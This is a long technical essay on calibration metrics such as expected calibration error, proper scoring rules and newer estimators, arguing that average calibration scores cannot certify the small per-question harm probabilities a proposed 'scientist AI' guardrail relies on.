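# Why average calibration scores cannot certify an AI's answers to rare and novel questions

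## What is calibration, and what would it have to show about a scientist AI?

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the predicted events happen. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain, on about 10% of the days for which it forecasts 10%, and so on for every probability it uses. Forecasters have studied calibration for about 75 years. Many machine-learning researchers took it up after it became clear that the probabilities deep neural networks give often do not match how often the networks are right. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counted 82 major ways to measure this mismatch and gave assurance in safety-critical settings as one reason to measure it. The most popular is expected calibration error (ECE), a single number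 that averages the gap between forecast and frequency over many questions.

Such a number matters more when software acts on the forecast without a person reviewing it first. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "scientist AI" that would estimate the chance that an answer or action leads to harm, and the software around it would block the answer or action if that chance were too high. Some of those estimates will concern questions that nobody has asked before. Whether a good average score is a reason to trust them depends on which cases the average includes and which quantities it compares.

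### The frequency and the true probability

For a yes-or-no question, X is the question together with all the information that comes with it, Y is the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and f(X) is the probability that the forecaster states. The query distribution describes how often different questions come up. For example, a chatbot may get a million questions about homework for every one about nerve agents. Every calibration score is relative to a query distribution, so the same forecaster's score can change if the mix of questions changes.

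A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every number p that it states,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

The upright bar means "given", and only the stated forecast comes after it. In Lane's smallest example, a system makes ten forecasts of 0.7 and is right on seven, which is perfect calibration. A single forecast of 0.7 cannot be perfectly calibrated, because only a group of questions has a frequency. The answer to one question is yes or no, so the forecast is off by 0.3 or 0.7.

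Someone about to act on a single answer wants a different quantity, the true probability:

t(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).

The quantity t(x) is the probability of a yes given everything in the question x that the forecaster could use. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, starts from the problem that nobody ever observes t(x). We can see whether it rained, but not whether the probability of rain was 0.3. We also can't tell from a bad score whether the weather is random or only looks random to a model too simple to follow it.

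A forecaster that always states the true probability t(x) is calibrated, but many calibrated forecasters don't. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls calibration a "strictly weaker" requirement. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for rain on the same day without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different collection of days. Neither number has to be the true probability for that day.

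### Expected calibration error, worked by hand

Real forecasters miss perfect calibration by some amount, and ECE measures the amount:

ECE = E | f(X) − P(Y = 1 | f(X)) |.

The outer bars denote the absolute value, and E is the average over the query distribution. For each number the forecaster states, the formula takes the gap between that number and the frequency of yes answers among the questions given that number. It then averages these gaps, weighting each by how often the forecaster states that number.

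Nobody knows the frequencies exactly, so evaluators estimate them from n answered questions. A forecaster that says 0.712 once and 0.713 once leaves too few cases at either number, and the usual remedy is binning: put similar forecasts in one group, or bin, and compute one frequency for the group. With n_b forecasts in bin b, the estimate is

estimated ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | average forecast in b − fraction of yes answers in b |.

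*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models as forecasters, uses this formula with ten bins. The estimate itself has errors. For example, misses in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin (*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, 2026).

Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions and only ever states 0.1 or 0.8.

| Stated probability | Questions | Yes answers | Observed frequency | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
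|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.05, which means the forecaster's probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by five percentage points on average. The forecaster is a little overconfident at both ends of the probability range.

The 600 questions that got a 0.1 might each have a true probability of 0.15. Or 500 of them might have a true probability of 0.02 and the other 100 a true probability of 0.80. That mixture also produces 90 yes answers on average (10 from the large group and 80 from the small one), so the ECE is still 0.05. But the forecaster is now wrong by 0.70 on 100 questions, and none of the 600 has the true probability of 0.15 that a reader might infer from the table.

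### Proper scoring rules

Other scores compare each forecast with its own answer. The Brier score is the squared difference (p − y)². The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. If the forecast is 0.8 and the answer is yes, the Brier score is 0.04 and the logarithmic score is 0.22; if the answer is no, they are 0.64 and 1.61. Over the 1,000 questions above, the averages are 0.154 and 0.489.

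Both are proper scoring rules, which means that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states its real belief. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. A forecaster that believes q and states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest there. Some natural-looking penalties lack this property. Under the plain distance |p − y|, a forecaster that believes 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest when it states 0. Training a model on this penalty would teach it to report every risk below one half as zero.

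A proper score rewards closeness to the true probability. Gopalan and Hu show that the expected squared penalty equals the average of (f(X) − t(X))² plus the average of (Y − t(X))², where f(X) is the forecast, t(X) is the true probability and Y is the outcome. Only the first term depends on the forecast, but the evaluator sees only the sum. An average of 0.154 could come from a perfect forecaster when outcomes are noisy or from a mediocre one when they are predictable.

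### What calibration is good for

The main argument for calibration is that people can make decisions with calibrated forecasts as if they were true probabilities. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so someone who knows p does best to carry it whenever p is at least 0.1. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who has only a perfectly calibrated forecast can do no better than to apply the same rule to the forecast, and that the same holds for any other decision and any other losses. Only calibrated forecasters have this property for every decision problem. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) makes the same argument in terms of regret, the payoff lost by following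 the forecasts instead of some better rule, which is never positive under perfect calibration.

A version of this result also holds for imperfect forecasters. Gopalan and Hu show that if a decision's payoffs are scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, a person who trusts the forecasts loses on average at most twice the ECE, compared with the best way of using the same forecasts. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, adds that calibration also matters to engineers because the payoff a decision maker expects from a calibrated predictor matches the payoff they get on average.

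These guarantees may be enough for someone who makes the same kind of decision every day. But Simeone also states that they hold on average over the observations, not for each one.

### The Predictor and its guardrail

The scientist AI is a design for a system that answers questions without pursuing goals. Its core is the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the research organisation developing the design, the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets the output 0.05. The training aims at a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from giving each possible theory of the world a prior weight and updating those weights on data by Bayes' rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety reason for this choice.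 If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action does harm, a system that settles on one theory may choose the wrong one. The posterior averages over both, so it still assigns the harm some probability.

The guardrail uses the same Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software has the Predictor estimate the probability that releasing it would cause a harm the designers have specified, and the probability of the same harm if the answer is withheld. If release raises the risk too much, the user gets the symbol "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds the answer. The 2025 paper proposes a similar check on other AI systems'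 actions, blocking those whose estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold.

### Why the guardrail needs small probabilities

A 30% chance of mass poisoning is an easy case. Decisions are harder when the probability of harm is near the threshold for blocking, and any sensible threshold for severe harms is low. Suppose a harmless release is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a blocked answer is worth 0.999, because blocking is a minor nuisance. Blocking is then the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above 0.001. For the forecaster with an ECE of 0.05, the umbrella theory guarantees that trusting its forecasts loses at most 0.10 per decision. But blocking every answer would lose at most 0.001 per decision, so the guarantee is true but useless here. The ECE would have to be 0.0005 for the guarantee to match the maximum loss from blocking everything.

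In the 2026 version of the design, the decision to withhold an answer depends explicitly on small probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the rise in risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and withhold an answer when the rise reaches a set threshold. Suppose the true risk is 0.001 if the system stays silent and 0.01 if it answers. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so with a threshold of 1, for example, the answer should be withheld. A Predictor that puts the risk at 0.001 in both cases finds no rise, and the answer is released. The mistake is tenfold as a ratio but only 0.009 as a difference, and ECE measures differences. Even a forecaster that stated 0.001 on every question of a test, when the frequency was 0.01, would have an ECE of only 0.009, less than a fifth of that in the worked example.

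The questions for which the guardrail matters are also rare. Most queries have nothing to do with toxins, so the few that do carry little weight in any average over all queries. Many of these questions are new in their details. When the guardrail blocks an answer, nobody finds out whether harm would have followed, so blocked cases provide no outcomes for checking calibration.

### What a certificate would have to state

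*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) sets the standard for trusting a predicted probability: a decision maker can read it as a true probability and use it to make the best possible decision. For a guardrail, a certificate to that effect would name a small set of questions G, a margin ε and an error rate δ, and it would state:

with confidence at least 1 − δ, | f(x) − t(x) | ≤ ε for every question x in G.

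A calibration score, even one measured without any error, supplies this instead:

the average over the query distribution of | f(X) − P(Y = 1 | f(X)) | is at most ε.

The certificate covers each question in G, while the score averages over the whole query distribution, so it can be excellent even when the forecasts on G are very poor. The certificate also compares the forecast with the true probability for the question at hand, while the score compares it with the frequency among all questions given the same forecast. In the worked example, the forecast was off by 0.70 on the first comparison and by 0.05 on the second. For a threshold of 0.001, the margin ε has to be smaller than 0.001, though the guardrail could use a one-sided version, which requires only that the true risk is not much higher than the stated one.

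The scientist AI's Predictor approximates the posterior, but Bengio and colleagues say the posterior can itself be wrong if there is too little data, the prior is bad or the set of theories leaves out the right one. A certificate about true probabilities would therefore have to bound both the Predictor's distance from the posterior and the posterior's distance from the truth. The 2026 paper does not base its argument on ECE, and it calls for attention to measures "beyond simply average calibration".

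Certificates of this form exist. Simeone describes one for the case where the same observation has come up n times with known outcomes. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability lies within a radius r of the observed frequency, and r shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The method assumes nothing about the world except that draws from it are independent, and it applies to one observation at a time, as a guardrail would need. But n counts only repetitions of that same observation, so it is zero for a question that nobody has asked before. Any assurance about such a question has to come from other questions or from an argument about how the forecaster works.

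## How reliably can expected calibration error be measured?

A published ECE is an estimate, and the evaluator's choice of bins and sample size can make it lower or higher than the true value. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers worked out how large these errors are, and estimators published in 2026 remove much of the problem for ordinary forecasters. But those estimators tend to underestimate ECE, so they don't provide the upper limit that a safety certificate needs.

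### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a bin covers forecasts from 0.6 to 0.7, and half the forecasts in it are 0.62 and half are 0.68. The answer is yes 72% of the time when the forecast is 0.62 and 58% of the time when it is 0.68. Every forecast is off by 0.10, but the average forecast and the overall frequency of yes answers are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the estimated ECE.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data binning can only err in this direction. Write C for P(Y = 1 | f(X)), the frequency of yes answers among all questions with the same forecast, and E_b for the average within bin b. Then

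| E_b [ f(X) − C ] | ≤ E_b | f(X) − C |.

For each bin, the gap in the binned formula is at most the bin's contribution to the true ECE. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which for absolute values means that the size of an average cannot exceed the average of the sizes. Weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts and adding up therefore gives a binned ECE that is at most the true one. By the same argument, splitting a bin in two never lowers the binned ECE.

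The binned error can be far below the true error. In a construction by Kumar and colleagues, the forecasts are spread evenly over a narrow band around 0.5, and every question gets a different one. Within each bin, the answer is yes for all the lower forecasts and no for all the higher ones, with the switch placed so that the fraction of yes answers equals the average forecast. The binned error is therefore 0. But every forecast is close to 0.5 while every answer is certain, so the true error is at least 0.49. For any set of bins fixed in advance, some pattern of answers produces this result.

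Real forecasters are unlikely to look like that, and Kumar and colleagues found a smaller effect on a real one. They took VGG16, an older image classifier, adjusted its probabilities with a standard method and measured its calibration on 25,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. The measured error was about 0.02 with the customary 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the actual error was at least twice as high. These figures are for a root-mean-square version of the error, which is the square root of the average squared gap, but ECE itself also rose with the number of bins. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the ECE results were too noisy to show whether the same was true.

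### Errors that chance adds

Using more bins does not always help, because each bin then holds fewer questions and its observed frequency is less reliable. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, isolated this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated forecaster. They drew its confidence levels from a distribution fitted to a real image classifier and drew each outcome with exactly the stated probability. They ran the test a million times, each with 200 samples and 15 bins. The true error was zero, but the estimates were systematically large.

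A short calculation gives the approximate size of the effect. Suppose n questions fall evenly into B bins, and a single outcome has a typical standard deviation s around its forecast (for a forecast of p, this is the square root of p(1 − p)). Each bin holds n/B outcomes, so their average has a standard deviation of s√(B/n). Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore show a gap of roughly that size in each bin, upward in some and downward in others. ECE takes absolute values, so these gaps do not cancel. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, and the weights of the bins add up to 1. Hence

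noise floor ≈ 0.8 × s × √(B/n).

Forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an s of about 0.4. With 10,000 answered questions and 15 bins, the floor is 0.8 × 0.4 × √(15/10,000), or about 0.012. With 200 questions it is about 0.09. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculated the floor for squared gaps when forecasts are evenly spread, which is almost exactly B/(6n). For 10,000 questions and 15 bins that is 0.00025, whose square root is 0.016. This agrees with the 0.012 above, because the root-mean-square size of a normal error is 1.25 times its average size.

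An ECE of 0.012 on such a test is not evidence of miscalibration, but it is also not evidence that the true ECE is much lower. For the guardrail described earlier, the ECE had to be 0.0005 for the decision guarantee to be useful. With the same bins and the same s, the noise floor falls to 0.0005 only after about 6 million answered questions. If nearly all the forecasts are close to 0, s is smaller and so is the floor. Roelofs and colleagues found the same limit in simulations. They needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above 10%.

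One way to improve the estimate is to subtract the error that chance alone would produce. Meteorologists devised a debiased estimator that does this for the squared calibration error, and Kumar and colleagues analysed it. If a forecaster says 0.8 on 100 questions and 84 of the answers are yes, the squared gap is 0.0016. The correction is 0.84 × 0.16 / 99, or about 0.0014, so chance would account for most of the apparent error. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins itself. Errors that cancel within a bin remain undetected after the correction.

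Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put the two errors into one bound. For bins of equal width, the estimate is off on average by at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n),

where L limits how fast the observed frequency can change as the forecast changes. The first term is the error hidden by binning and the second is the noise. More bins shrink the first and enlarge the second. The best number of bins grows like the cube root of n, and the remaining error then shrinks like 1 over the cube root of n, so an estimate ten times as accurate takes a thousand times as many answers. Futami and Fujisawa also point out that the binned ECE is, on average, neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one. An evaluator cannot even treat it as a cautious figure.

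### Bins that change the ranking

Errors of this kind would matter less if they affected all forecasters equally, because comparisons between them would still be valid. Roelofs and colleagues tested whether they do, using ten image classifiers and three recalibration methods, which adjust a model's probabilities after training. For each classifier, they determined the best method from smooth curves fitted to its results, then checked whether a binned estimate led to the same choice. The usual estimate, with 15 bins of equal width, did so for 3 of the 10 classifiers, which is about what choosing among the three methods at random would achieve.

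A different choice of bins was right in 7 of 10 cases. Roelofs and colleagues gave every bin the same number of questions and kept adding bins as long as the frequency of yes answers rose from each bin to the next. Ten cases are few, and the "best" method was itself an estimate. The procedure also assumes that higher forecasts go with higher frequencies, which is reasonable for most trained classifiers but false in the construction with a binned error of 0. Still, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two other studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. An ECE reported without its binning scheme and sample size is hard to interpret.

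### A jump in the definition itself

Some problems with measuring ECE remain even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. A forecaster that assigns yes a probability of 0.5 on both has an ECE of 0, although it cannot tell them apart. If it instead assigns 0.51 to the question whose answer is yes and 0.49 to the other, both forecasts move 0.01 in the right direction and its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.2401. But its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49, because the questions given 0.51 now all have the answer yes and those given 0.49 all have the answer no, a gap of 0.49 in each case.

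Binning can hide or reveal the jump, depending on where the bin edges fall. With 15 equal-width bins, 0.49 and 0.51 both fall in the middle bin, and the binned ECE is 0. With 10 equal-width bins, an edge at 0.5 separates them, and the binned ECE is 0.49.

The example is fairly realistic, because a neural network may give a slightly different probability to every question. If no two questions share a forecast, then conditioning on the forecast is the same as conditioning on the question, and C is the true probability t(X). The ECE, as defined, is then the average distance between the forecast and the true probability. That is much closer to what a user of the guardrail wants to know, but nobody can measure it from answered questions, because no two of them share a forecast.

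Chatterjee and Barber give a precise form of this impossibility for the squared error. Suppose the forecasts are all very close to 0.5 and each is for a different question. In one world, every answer is a fair coin toss, and the squared error is essentially 0. In another, a single coin toss fixed each answer long ago, so the true probabilities are all 0 or 1 and the squared error is about 0.25. A sample in which no question repeats looks the same in both worlds, so any estimator must be off by about 0.125 or more in one of them, however large the sample.

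How much ECE's jumps matter in practice is open to dispute. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) smoothed the forecasts slightly to make a continuous version of ECE, then compared it with ordinary binned ECE on trained image classifiers. The two stayed close, so the jumps may be avoidable in practice. This is reassuring about typical models on typical test sets, but a test on typical images cannot rule out an adversarial pattern or a forecaster whose errors alternate quickly.

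### Distance from calibration and smooth calibration

Błasiok and colleagues proposed to begin with a definition that has no jump. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = the minimum of E | f(X) − g(X) | over all perfectly calibrated forecasters g.

In the two-question example, the forecasts 0.51 and 0.49 are each 0.01 away from the calibrated pair 0.5 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.01. If every forecast moves by at most 0.01, the distance changes by at most 0.01.

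The distance is defined using the questions themselves, but a calibration record usually holds only forecasts and answers. Błasiok and colleagues constructed two cases with identical records but different distances, one of order α and the other of order α², for example 0.1 and 0.01. They proved that no measure based on the record alone can narrow the range further.

Smooth calibration error comes as close as that limit allows. Each forecast value v gets a weight w(v) between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do. The error is the largest average of w(f(X)) × (Y − f(X)) that such weights can produce. Without the limit on differences, the best weights would be +1 wherever the forecasts are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, and the result would be the ECE. With it, the weights for 0.51 and 0.49 can differ by only 0.02, so the error is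 0.245 × 0.02, or 0.0049. Smooth calibration error can be computed efficiently and estimated from a finite sample for any forecaster.

| Measure | Forecasts 0.5 and 0.5 | Forecasts 0.51 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.2401 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0 | 0.49 |
| Binned ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | 0 | 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.0049 |

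Błasiok and colleagues suggest a simpler method for evaluators who want to keep their bins, which is to add the bin width to the binned ECE. With unlimited data, the sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, because the added width accounts for errors that can cancel out within a bin. With 15 equal bins the width is 0.067, so the sum is at least 0.067 for every forecaster.

### The price for decision makers

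A measure that changes gradually is easier to estimate, but decisions often change abruptly. A guardrail that blocks above a threshold of 0.001, for example, blocks at 0.00101 but not at 0.00099. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three quarters of the answers are yes, so a forecaster that always says 0.75 is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster says very slightly less than 0.75 when the answer is yes and very slightly more when it is no. Its distance from calibration can be made as close to 0 as one likes, yet someone who acts only when the forecast is at least 0.75 will act whenever the answer is no and never when it is yes. Under the paper's loss function, the average loss is 0.375 per decision, whereas acting only when the forecast is below 0.75 would reduce it to 0.

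ECE detects this case, since it is 0.375 for the second forecaster in the limit. But ECE can also overstate the loss from trusting forecasts. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024), a forecaster says 0.4 when the frequency is 0.2 and 0.6 when it is 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing by trusting these forecasts. Hu and Wu proposed measuring calibration by the most that any decision maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the forecasts. This loss is at least the square of the ECE and, by the earlier bound, at most twice the ECE. A small distance from calibration or a small smooth calibration error does not guarantee that this loss is small.

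The loss itself is impossible to estimate reliably. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* proves that no measure can both protect everyone who takes the forecasts at face value and shrink to zero on samples from a calibrated forecaster. The proof uses a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The forecasts in any finite sample are all different, so replacing each one with the answer that followed would appear to improve a squared-error payoff by at least 1/9, however large the sample.

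Rossellini and colleagues offer one of two ways around this result, which is to limit the alternative rules considered in hindsight. Their Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest value of | E[(Y − f(X)) × 1{f(X) in I}] | over all intervals I of forecasts, where the last factor is 1 if the forecast lies in I and 0 otherwise. It can be estimated with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, and it limits how much worse acting on a threshold can be than any other rule under which higher forecasts never lead to less action. That suits a guardrail, which should not block medium risks while letting high ones through.

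The other way is to change how people use the forecasts. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, the decision maker rounds the forecast to a grid and acts on the rounded number. For the simplest version, based on binned ECE, the best number of grid steps is on the order of the cube root of the number of test questions. A million questions would support steps of about 0.01, and steps of 0.001 would require about a billion. The paper's own measure, a soft-binned form of the decision loss, comes close to the best possible accuracy for a given sample, but it too protects only people who act on suitably coarsened forecasts. If a guardrail has a threshold of 0.001, rounding to the nearest 0.01 would turn forecasts just above and just below the threshold into zero.

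### The estimators of 2026

Lane counts about ten new calibration measures a year. Two from 2026 are meant to estimate the original quantity without bins.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *V-ECE* that calibration error is what a forecaster could gain by having its forecasts corrected. To estimate it for yes-or-no questions, they split the answered questions into five parts and use four of them to fit a curve that predicts how often the answer is yes from the forecast. On the fifth part, they use the curve only to guess the direction of the error. If the curve lies above the forecast, they record Y − f(X), and if it lies below, they record f(X) − Y, where f(X) is the forecast probability of yes and Y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. They repeat this for each of the five parts and average the results.

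If every guess about whether a forecast is too high or too low is right, the average equals the true ECE apart from sampling noise. Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and the frequency is 0.6. A correct guess contributes 0.1 on average and a wrong one −0.1, so wrong guesses can only lower the expected result. Noise in the test answers cannot inflate it either, because the curve is fitted without them. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true ECE in expectation, and its expected value for a perfectly calibrated forecaster is zero, with no noise floor.

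Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 classifiers whose true error they knew, because they had replaced the real answers with random ones drawn from a known frequency curve. Most of the estimators that used the same answers for fitting and testing overestimated the ECE in 69% to 98% of the trials. The variants of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%, and their typical estimate was 84% of the true ECE. Ordinary ECE with an equal number of questions in each bin was about as accurate overall on this task, and estimators of the older kind were better at ranking models by their ECE. The main difference here is that V-ECE usually underestimates the error instead of overestimating it. V-ECE can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. When the forecasts are harm probabilities below one half, overconfidence means that the stated risk is too low, which is the dangerous direction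 for a guardrail.

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE estimates calibration error without bins or a fitted curve. The evaluator sorts the questions by forecast, computes the difference Y − f(X) for each, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. If two questions share a forecast of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.6, each difference averages −0.1. Their chance errors are independent, so the product averages 0.01, which is the squared calibration error. Squaring a single difference would give 0.25 on average, nearly all of it noise. Neighbours in the sorted list rarely have identical forecasts, but theirs are close enough for the method to work if the frequency does not change sharply from one forecast to the next.

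The expected value of rankECE is never above the true squared error, and with at least four questions it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. It also detects errors that wide bins miss. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, the forecasts alternate between 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high, and this pattern repeats 25 times over the range of forecasts. The true squared error is 0.04. Their bounds put the ten-bin version at 0.016 or less, even with unlimited data, and the expected rankECE at 0.038 or more with 10,000 questions. On four pretrained models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, rankECE was closer than the binned versions to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews.

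Both methods can still fail in the worst cases. If the errors change direction over ranges of probability too narrow for the sample to resolve, V-ECE cannot reliably determine their directions and the neighbours in rankECE have unrelated errors, so both estimates can be near zero when the true error is large. Both methods also give only lower bounds. A high value is good evidence that a forecaster is miscalibrated, but a low value does not establish that it is calibrated, as a certificate would need to. Rossellini and colleagues point to earlier proofs that useful upper confidence limits for ECE cannot be obtained without assumptions about the forecaster. The exception is a forecaster that uses only a small, fixed set of probabilities, because the frequency of outcomes at each one can be checked directly. Kumar and colleagues recommended building forecasters that way for this reason.

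### The average that remains

Even a perfect estimator with unlimited data would give the ECE for only one query distribution. In one version of the first worked example, the 600 forecasts of 0.1 covered 500 questions with a true probability of 0.02 and 100 with 0.80. If the mix changes to 300 of each and the forecasts stay the same, the frequency of yes answers among those forecasts rises from 0.15 to 0.41, and the ECE rises from 0.05 to about 0.21. An evaluator could not predict the new ECE from the forecasts and answers in the first test, because they do not record which of the 600 questions belonged to which kind.

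## Can a forecaster that knows nothing pass a calibration test?

A forecaster can have an ECE of zero without knowing anything about individual questions. Suppose 1% of the questions in a large set have the answer yes, and a forecaster gives every question a probability of 0.01. All the questions then fall into one group, where the forecast and the frequency of yes answers are both 0.01, so the ECE is 0. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) do the same calculation for a language model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model's calibration error is exactly zero, but its confidence cannot help a user tell a right answer from a wrong one.

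Such a forecaster would be useless as a guardrail. It would block every answer at a blocking threshold of 0.001 and release every answer at a threshold of 0.05. The version of the guardrail that checks for a rise in risk would never detect one, because the forecast is 0.01 whether the system answers or stays silent.

### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score can tell this forecaster from a better one. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. For each number p_k that the forecaster states, let w_k be the share of questions with that forecast and o_k the frequency of yes answers among them. Let o be the base rate, the fraction of yes answers in the whole set. Then

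Brier score = Σ w_k (p_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum is the reliability, a squared version of calibration error that is 0 under perfect calibration. The second is the resolution, which grows as the forecaster sorts questions into groups whose frequencies are further from the base rate. The last term, the uncertainty, depends only on the questions. The formula holds because the average squared penalty among the questions with forecast p_k is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaged over all the questions, (p_k − o_k)² gives the reliability, and o_k(1 − o_k) gives the uncertainty, o(1 − o), minus the resolution.

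Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated on the same 10,000 questions, 100 of which have the answer yes. One always says 0.01. The other says 0.5 on 100 questions, 50 of which turn out yes, and about 0.005 on the remaining 9,900, 50 of which also turn out yes.

| | Always 0.01 | 0.5 or about 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
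| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0075 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.056 | 0.038 |

Nearly all of the resolution comes from the 100 questions with a forecast of 0.5, which contribute 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.01)² = 0.0024. If "yes" means that an answer would cause harm, a guardrail that blocked those 100 answers would prevent half of the harm but also block 50 harmless answers. A guardrail that used the constant forecaster would have to block every answer or none, whatever its threshold.

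A forecaster can fail a calibration test and still be more useful than one that passes. In an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022), it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. A forecaster that always says 50% has an ECE of 0 over any even number of days. One that says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has an ECE of 0.25, but its Brier score is 0.0625, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.25. Its fault is easy to repair, since anyone who has seen its record can read 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Foster and Hart prove that a similar repair works day by day, without hindsight. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast lowers the Brier score in the long run by the full reliability term, whatever the weather. No relabelling can help the forecaster that always says 50%, because it never distinguished one day from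 another. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score and not by a calibration test alone.

The constant forecaster lacks what statisticians call refinement and sharpness. In 1983 Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg called one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if someone could produce the second one's forecasts from the first one's without looking at the questions. In the 1% example, replacing every 0.5 and every 0.005 with 0.01 turns the better forecaster into the constant one, and no rule does the reverse. A more refined forecaster does at least as well under every proper scoring rule, and the constant forecaster is the least refined. Forecasts are sharp if they lie close to 0 or 1, whatever the outcomes. Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues advise forecasters to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, because anyone can be perfectly sharp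 by saying 0 or 1 at random. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts equals the resolution.

Language models can be weak in this second respect too. Matta and colleagues asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,500 short factual questions and had it state the probability that each answer was correct. A right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one about 56% of the time (counting ties as half), where chance would give 50%. The calibration error was also very large. Mapping the stated probabilities to observed frequencies could remove much of that error, but a map that preserves their order would leave the 56% unchanged. Confidence based on how often 16 sampled answers agreed did much better, at about 83%. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents'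 stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Calibration against an opponent

The constant forecaster does know the base rate. If the base rate is unknown or drifts, a constant forecast can be badly off. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. In their game, the forecaster states a probability of rain each day, and an opponent who may know the forecaster's method and whole record decides whether it rains. The forecaster can still make the average gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies as small as it likes. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that many journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

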